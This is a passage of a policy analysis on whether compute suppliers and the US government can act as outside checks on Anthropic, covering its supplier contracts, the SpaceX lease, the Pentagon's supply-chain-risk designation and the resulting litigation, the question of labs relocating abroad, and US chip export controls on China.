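These contracts also make it expensive for Anthropic to stop, because it would still have to pay for chips it left idle. Amodei wrote in September that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves AI models. Slowing down would cost Anthropic less than stopping, because it could move chips from training to serving customers, whose demand exceeded what it could supply for much of 2026. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

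Anthropic can probably pay the first instalments. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, and its share sale in November raised about $81 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders. Later payments will be harder to meet. Business Today reports that more than $450 billion falls due by 2030. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

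### Landlords that invest, resell and compete

Microsoft's November 2025 deal with Anthropic shows how many roles one supplier can have. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft also made Claude available to Copilot users and Azure's business customers. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* quotes Nadella predicting that the two companies would increasingly be each other's customers. Microsoft already owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

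Amazon and Google have similar roles and matter more to Anthropic's sales. In 2025, 47% of its sales, or $2.16 billion, went through the two companies, which charged about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. A customer who already keeps its data on Amazon's cloud can add Claude to the same bill without signing a separate contract with Anthropic. If Amazon or Google ended the relationship, Anthropic would lose customers as well as servers, and finding other servers would not bring those customers back. The fees the two companies collect are small compared with the rent Anthropic pays them, which comes to at least $221 billion over the life of the contracts.

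Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover part of its quarterly payments to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake. Google and AMD also make part of their funding conditional on Anthropic leasing their equipment or putting it into service. According to UA.News, Anthropic argues that money from the share sale could give it more freedom to choose equipment, which suggests that its earlier funding had limited the choice.

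In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It warns that suppliers' compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so they list nearly everything that could go wrong. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk realistic enough to disclose, but it isn't evidence that a supplier has threatened Anthropic.

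The suppliers have little formal say in Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. A single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board. By contrast, Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI came with approval rights that let it block major decisions. To influence Anthropic, its suppliers would have to rely mostly on their contracts, their loans and the machines they supply.

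Anthropic is trying to change who owns those machines through a plan called Anthropic Direct. Until recently it mostly rented finished cloud services, but under the plan it leases chips itself, while other companies provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centres. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes the plan as a way to depend less on suppliers that compete with Anthropic. Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to switch when one supplier raises its price or runs out.

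In the largest deal of this kind that Anthropic has announced, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027. The deal shifts some of Anthropic's dependence to a lessor that has no AI model of its own to protect and is mainly interested in the lease payments. Anthropic will still need Google to design the next generation of chips and someone to supply the power.

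### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI lab and now competes with Claude through its Grok models. In February 2026 Musk accused Claude of hating several groups, including white people, Asians and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). In early May, after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he said he was impressed. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

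SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public too, and its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), revealed the price two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity increased. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus II, a newer site where SpaceX was training its next Grok model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its total on the monthly price, assuming that neither company would leave early.

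On 28 May Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period, and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. His description is consistent with a contract running to 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that SpaceX's final prospectus ruled out notice during the first three months. With the 90 days' notice, Anthropic could therefore be sure of the capacity for about 180 days. The rest of the three years depended on both companies wanting to continue.

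SpaceX soon also cited the exit clause when it declined to file the agreements publicly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, had asked whether SpaceX had considered filing them as public exhibits. Companies generally have to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX answered that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and because the shortage of compute would let it easily pass the capacity to other customers.

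The lease has grown since then. Anthropic's October filing describes several agreements, signed or amended between May and October, that together allow up to $120.5 billion of spending. The price will be about $3.1 billion a month, about two and a half times the June price, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can still end an agreement on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period. The first of these periods ends in January 2027 and the second in March 2027, so the earliest exits fall between April and June 2027.

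Anthropic's amendment of 10 November left these terms unchanged. The next day, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X, claiming that the SpaceX contract would not extend beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae, which reported the exchange on 17 November, knew of no notice from either side.

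### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

Musk has also said that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Such a right would let SpaceX stop a lab because of what its models do, and it is the closest any of Anthropic's suppliers has come to claiming an outside check on the company.

The two companies' prospectuses mention the notice period in their descriptions of the lease terms, but no condition about harm. The full agreements may contain one, but SpaceX did not file them, so Musk's statement is the only public evidence for it. A contract could include such a condition, since cloud companies routinely forbid certain uses of their servers, but "harms humanity" would be an unusually vague ground for ending a lease worth billions of dollars a month.

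The vagueness matters before early 2027, while SpaceX still needs a reason to leave. If it cut Anthropic off on this ground, Anthropic would presumably challenge the decision, and a judge or arbitrator would have to decide what the phrase means and whether Claude had done it. From early 2027 SpaceX can give notice without a reason, so Musk could end the deal because he thought Claude had harmed someone, even if nobody agreed with him.

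Musk's record suggests that he would interpret harm broadly. His accusation in February was about bias in Claude's answers, which he described as a threat to humankind. He also competes with Anthropic. If SpaceX ended the lease and used the chips for Grok, an outsider could not easily tell whether it had acted to protect humanity or to train a better model, and Musk himself might not be able to separate the two motives.

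The 90-day notice period would also be far too long in the emergency Musk describes, where a model is doing serious harm. An emergency clause would have to let SpaceX cut off the compute immediately, and a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to refuse one, because its customers would then depend on a competitor's day-to-day judgement.

### What Anthropic would lose in 90 days

Anthropic does not disclose in its prospectus how many gigawatts it uses. If the total is roughly 3.5 gigawatts, the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 are about 9% of it. Losing them would hurt Anthropic but not threaten its survival. It could keep serving every customer as before by taking the whole loss out of training, research and internal use. Those made up at least two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so they would shrink by about an eighth. If Anthropic protected research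 instead, it would probably bring back the old session limits for customers.

Anthropic now rents more from SpaceX than Colossus 1. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX earned 34.5% of its revenue, about $5 billion, from one compute customer, which its filings call Customer B. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter, and Cape Fear Advisors finds that the payments fit the terms of the lease. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so SpaceX received roughly half of that, though the two companies may record the payments at different times.

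Half of the spending probably buys less than half of the capacity, since compute obtained at short notice tends to cost more than compute ordered years ahead. In June, $1.25 billion a month rented about 325,000 chips, so at the same price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent roughly 800,000. The true number is likely lower because the newest chips cost more to rent, but it would still be large compared with the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.

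Anthropic could not replace that much in 90 days if it usually orders 12 to 18 months ahead. It would have to suspend most of its research, ration customers severely, or do some of both. The timing helps a little, because SpaceX cannot take the capacity back before April 2027, and other suppliers should be delivering more by then. Microsoft's contract started in November 2026, and the first of the new Broadcom equipment should arrive during 2027. If those deliveries come on time, Anthropic could use SpaceX's capacity as a stopgap and end the contract itself. If they are late, Anthropic will most need SpaceX's capacity when SpaceX becomes free to withdraw it.

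### Who could afford to withhold

SpaceX would also lose a major source of revenue if it ended the lease. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic has overtaken the American government as SpaceX's largest customer, and that SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit in the third quarter. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other customers, but it had a legal reason to say so, and the lease was much smaller then. Google, which also rents from SpaceX, pays about $920 million a month. SpaceX would need more than three new customers of that size to replace Anthropic at the full rate, unless it used the chips itself.

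Scarcity still makes this easier for SpaceX than for a landlord with specialised equipment, because nearly every lab can use Nvidia chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to lease again, because fewer customers have software for them. Broadcom has taken on part of this risk in the $63 billion deal. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the money still owed, Broadcom must pay the difference. With $40 billion owed, for example, 72.5% is $29 billion, so if the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion. Broadcom therefore has a strong incentive to keep Anthropic in business and little to gain from disciplining it.

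Amazon and Google are in a similar position for different reasons. They own shares in Anthropic, earn fees from selling Claude, and have contracts with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion each. Their own models might gain customers if Claude disappeared, but probably not enough to offset those losses, and the contracts leave them few lawful ways to cut Anthropic off. They could still put pressure on Anthropic by delivering new capacity slowly, reserving their best chips for their own labs, or asking for more money at renewal. The warning about compute being "curtailed" or "repriced" covers all of these. Such pressure would affect how much Anthropic can build, and suppliers could apply it for reasons unrelated to whether Anthropic behaves well.

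SpaceX comes closest to meeting the first three conditions for a check. From early 2027 it can withhold the compute, Anthropic would struggle to replace all of it in time, and SpaceX could probably absorb the lost revenue while compute stays scarce. SpaceX has also given a reason it might do so that relates to Anthropic's conduct. But the contract does not require a reason, and Musk's other motives all give him grounds to withhold the compute anyway.

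Accountability is weaker still. SpaceX has been listed since June 2026, but its shareholders can only ask whether ending the lease was good for SpaceX. The SEC can ask whether it told investors enough. A competition authority might object if SpaceX cut off a rival to help Grok, although the British investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI took 15 months and ended with a finding that the regulator had no jurisdiction. None of them is responsible for deciding whether Claude is dangerous. A government does have a public mandate to make that sort of judgement, and in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon tried to enforce its own judgement through the lab's suppliers.

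## The Pentagon and Anthropic: reaching a lab through its suppliers

The American Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave it looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to attack. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two.

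The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 he met Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that vendors would never hold a veto over it.

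He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

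Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What "any commercial activity" would have cut off

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the government as a customer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) found that the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025, under an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's annualised revenue at the time was $14 billion.

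Anthropic could not do without its suppliers, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all military contractors. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting Anthropic servers and Nvidia from selling it chips. It would also have closed off the two clouds through which Anthropic made nearly half of its 2025 sales. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that this would be "a death blow". Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, said Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and called the order "attempted corporate murder".

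An order of this kind bypasses the protection a lab normally has from using several suppliers. Hegseth's order applied to nearly every large American cloud company at once, so Anthropic would have had to look for compute among firms that did no business with the American military, few of which have large numbers of AI chips. The government was relying on each supplier to value its military contracts more than Anthropic's business, so it would not have needed to own or seize any hardware.

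Lawyers doubted from the start that Hegseth had this authority. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, said the law let the Pentagon control only what contractors did under their defence contracts, and that courts would quickly throw out anything broader. He added that the administration might try it anyway.

### How the ban narrowed

The formal documents were much narrower than the post. On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations, which Anthropic received the next day. They barred its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the department's chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days. A ban on using Claude in military work doesn't stop a contractor from renting servers to Anthropic, since the contractor is then the seller. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on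 projects unrelated to defence.

The Justice Department later took much the same view in court. It said contractors could keep using Claude for commercial customers and even for other federal agencies, and it conceded that Hegseth's wider order had no basis in any statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley.

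But the Pentagon never withdrew that order. When the judge asked whether the Pentagon would agree to an injunction against the order, the government's lawyer refused and said the department "will take action as needed". The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such an order without legal authority by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a bid for this reason would have trouble proving it.

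The big suppliers nevertheless kept Anthropic as a customer, and Anthropic made several of its largest compute deals that spring, including the lease from SpaceX, itself a large government contractor. These deals are only weak evidence of how the suppliers would have behaved if the order had been enforceable, because the California court had blocked it with a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

As evidence of harm, Anthropic said that more than a hundred businesses had asked what the designation meant for them, and that one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 and between half and all of its business from defence contractors and similar clients. It made this estimate while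 seeking an injunction, and its revenue grew enormously after it obtained one.

The narrower ban can also lead contractors to stop using Claude for work it doesn't legally cover. According to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review, contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered contract, but it is unclear whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. The summary predicts that this uncertainty will lead some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely.

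### Two statutes and two results

Each designation rested on a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the broader law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defence procurement | The whole federal government |
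| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

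In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that § 3252 is about covert attacks, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary. She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. His four-page assessment was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" to a deal.

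Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not, because it hands over a finished model and has no access to it once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Anthropic therefore had much less power to withhold Claude than the Pentagon had claimed. A lab often can't switch off a model it trained, because that power lies with whoever operates the machines the model runs on.

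Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In her view, the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit had already shown the Pentagon more deference in April, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

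In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Their decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intent, like "sabotage" and "maliciously" beside it. The majority read it as neutral about intent, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating how it works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic did this with "noble intentions".

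The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option. It thought he could reasonably prefer a complete break with Anthropic to checking every Pentagon system that used Claude. It doubted that the label had done much damage, because Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts like the others on the list. She warned that a broader reading would let the government exclude any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a company that sells online software and can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. That company could therefore "deny" the government access to its product, which alone might make it a supply chain risk on the majority's reading. The same would presumably apply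 to cloud companies, whose standard terms let them suspend a customer.

Because the statutes differ, the D.C. Circuit could reject Lin's result without disputing her reading of § 3252. The two courts disagree more directly about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority found that it acted because of the contract dispute. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because he offered Anthropic a way out through the contract and didn't ask the company to stop talking. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding that the company's advocacy played no part. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin had to consider Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the strongest language of punishment,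 while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott that would have reached Anthropic's compute.

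### Restricting the models instead of the machines

In June 2026 the government imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone, including its American customers. It lost no compute and could reuse the chips that had been serving those models.

The restrictions got the government a much quicker and more precise result than Hegseth's order did. They applied to Anthropic directly, so no cloud company had to choose between two customers. They also stopped only two models, whereas a loss of servers would have affected every version of Claude and everyone who used it. If a government is concerned about what one model can do, a rule about that model is the better tool, provided the lab obeys it.

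Compute matters more if a lab disobeys a government order to stop offering a model. The government could then order the companies that own the servers to switch the model off, and those companies would have little reason to risk prosecution for a customer. Because Anthropic complied, the June restrictions did not test this, but they do show that a government can stop a lab from offering a model even when the lab has enough chips to run it.

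### Why a lab probably cannot move abroad

A lab that objected to such orders might consider leaving the country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily prevent this and probably would. It gives Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example of what might make a lab want to leave.

Redwood argues that a lab would have to move its chips, staff, money and models abroad to escape the government's influence, since renting from American cloud companies would leave it exposed. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can change without Congress. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the lab still owns it, so the lab would need permission to move its own hardware.

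The president could stop a lab from moving abroad even if it left its chips behind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A move would almost certainly involve foreign landlords, banks or partners, so he could freeze the lab's funds and forbid the transfer of its models. Banks and cloud companies that helped would also be breaking the law.

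A lab also could not leave in secret. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, and a frontier lab would need to move millions. If its staff escaped with only their knowledge, they would have to build a new company without American investors or any bank that wants to do business in the United States. Washington could also pressure chip manufacturers not to supply the new company by threatening their access to American equipment, as it did when it cut Huawei off from TSMC.

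The physical part of this argument is strong. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and few other countries could host a replacement for it. Even a lab with data centres abroad would need new chips within a few years and would have to buy them from manufacturers that the US government can threaten.

The legal part is less certain. The emergency law requires a threat from abroad, and a court might not accept that an American company's wish to move is one. Redwood thinks courts would read the condition broadly. It discounts a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs because tariffs are taxes, not outright bans. In Anthropic's own case, one court blocked the measures against it within a month, but another refused to suspend the narrower designation. A lab trying to leave would need to win quickly, because if the government froze its accounts for even a few months, the lab could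 become unable to pay its staff and cloud bills before any court ruled in its favour.

Redwood's case is weakest on a gradual departure. The Biden administration issued a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. A lab could place more of each year's new capacity abroad, perhaps without any single step dramatic enough to provoke an order. Redwood expects officials to object to this too, but that is a prediction about politics, and Redwood says it found no good estimates of where each lab's compute is. The lab would also remain tied to American banks and suppliers for years.

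If Redwood is right, labs cannot credibly threaten to leave the country when they bargain over regulation. The government could also more easily keep a lab in the country than take it over. Redwood thinks a takeover would need the consent of Congress. Blocking a move keeps the lab and its suppliers where the government can give them further orders, though it does not by itself change how the lab behaves.

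### Public authority or punishment

The case for the Pentagon is that an elected government decides how its armed forces operate, and a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule it. If Claude refused a lawful order in combat, soldiers, not Anthropic, would bear the consequences. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks it considered necessary. Nobody elected Amodei, who runs a private company, to decide where surveillance law falls short. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

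The opposing view is that the government used its power over other companies to punish Anthropic for its safety limits. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, called the label "plain old bullying" and argued that nobody seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage anything. The government's conduct supports this view. The president's ban covered agencies with no military role, such as the one that oversees housing finance. By April, White House officials were talking with Anthropic about how to work together on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

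Each view is right about a different part of what the government did. Refusing to buy Claude and keeping it out of military contracts are ordinary uses of public authority, even if Henderson is right that Congress meant the supply chain label for saboteurs. The order against all commercial activity with Anthropic is much harder to defend. The Pentagon could replace Claude with another model whether or not Amazon rented servers to Anthropic, so the only purpose of cutting off those servers would have been to hurt the company or force it to give in.

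That order came closer to an outside check than anything Anthropic's suppliers have done on their own. The government's reason concerned the lab's conduct, and the order was subject to review by a court, which stopped it within a month. But the government objected to Anthropic's refusal to remove two safety limits, so if the order had worked, it would have made the lab less cautious. The order also gave other labs a reason to avoid such limits. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI told the court that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the technology's risks.

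## US chip export controls and Chinese AI providers

US export controls are the longest test so far of deliberately denying compute. They have withheld AI chips from Chinese companies since October 2022, whereas a court stopped the Pentagon's order against Anthropic within a month. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, runs the controls. It has described their aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

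Anthropic could have ended its dispute with Hegseth by changing its terms as he wanted. A Chinese lab can't get out of the US chip controls by making concessions, because they depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A lab that tests its models carefully faces the same limits as one that doesn't, so the controls are not an outside check on any lab's conduct. They do show whether a government can withhold compute for years, what the government loses by doing so, and how well the targets find substitutes.

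### Four years of rules and reversals

The first rule limited both a chip's computing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and sold it to China legally for about seven months. BIS blocked these sales in October 2023 by replacing the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them, and restricted more chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. That round aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024).

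Each round of controls was stricter than the last until 2025, when the policy began to change direction every few months. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025, agreed in July to allow it again, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which China still could not buy.

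BIS added this to its rules in January 2026, with conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia could not use production capacity that American customers needed, and could send China at most half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them there.

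Almost none of the chips that the US approved for Chinese buyers arrived. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, and that none had shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and on 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

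For much of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep H200s out of China. Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) adds that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the US so that Washington could collect its tariff. The tariff may therefore have made the chips harder to sell.

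### Chips, machines and memory

The controls cover three things that a Chinese AI company or its suppliers would need, and each takes effect at a different speed.

| What the US restricts | What it prevents | When China feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Buying the current generation | Within months, though installed chips keep running |
| Chipmaking equipment | Building more and better factories | Over years, as existing factories fall behind |
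| High-bandwidth memory | Turning Chinese processors into usable AI chips | Once earlier stocks run out |

The ban on finished chips takes effect the fastest of the three controls and is also the easiest to get around, because chips are small, valuable and usable anywhere with power.

Equipment is harder to smuggle and much harder to copy, but a factory keeps the machines it already has. China also still buys many older tools, and will account for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An equipment control could work quickly only by restricting maintenance, because lithography machines need regular servicing by their makers. A bill now before Congress originally banned this servicing for restricted tools, but its sponsors have softened the ban to a requirement for American permission.

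Memory seems to be the tightest limit on Chinese chip production. Epoch AI expects it to hold Huawei's 2026 output to less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. Nvidia has to compete for memory too, but it can outbid phone makers. Huawei can't legally buy the main suppliers' most advanced memory, so its output depends on how fast Chinese manufacturers learn to make their own. The figure leaves out other Chinese chip designers, but total domestic supply is probably still far below Nvidia's.

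Until recently, Chinese designers could also have a foreign factory make their chips. The factory could approve these orders through its own checks, without a licence. BIS narrowed that route in November 2026, in a rule that also addressed a much larger gap.

### Renting the chips China cannot buy

The October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies could therefore rent time on the restricted chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National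 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

American cloud companies also rented computing capacity to Chinese firms. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the top customers at Oracle and Google. These cloud companies also supply OpenAI and Anthropic, so Chinese labs have been competing with American ones for capacity from the same providers.

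The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that rented foreign capacity would make up 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. About three quarters of this rented capacity is in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The institute expects China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, and the rented part from about 1 million to 2.8 million. Without new rules, rented chips would have supplied over two fifths of that growth.

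Chips rented in foreign data centres matter even more for training, which needs many chips working closely together. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they provide about a fifth of China's total compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because foreign data centres hold much larger clusters than those China builds from its own chips. That third comes to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. These estimates come from ChinaTalk's own model and could easily change again, since the April version put the rented share of total compute at over a third.

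The November rule took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies computing power above a set threshold. BIS measures computing power by multiplying a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold of 12 million equals 758 H100s, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centres.

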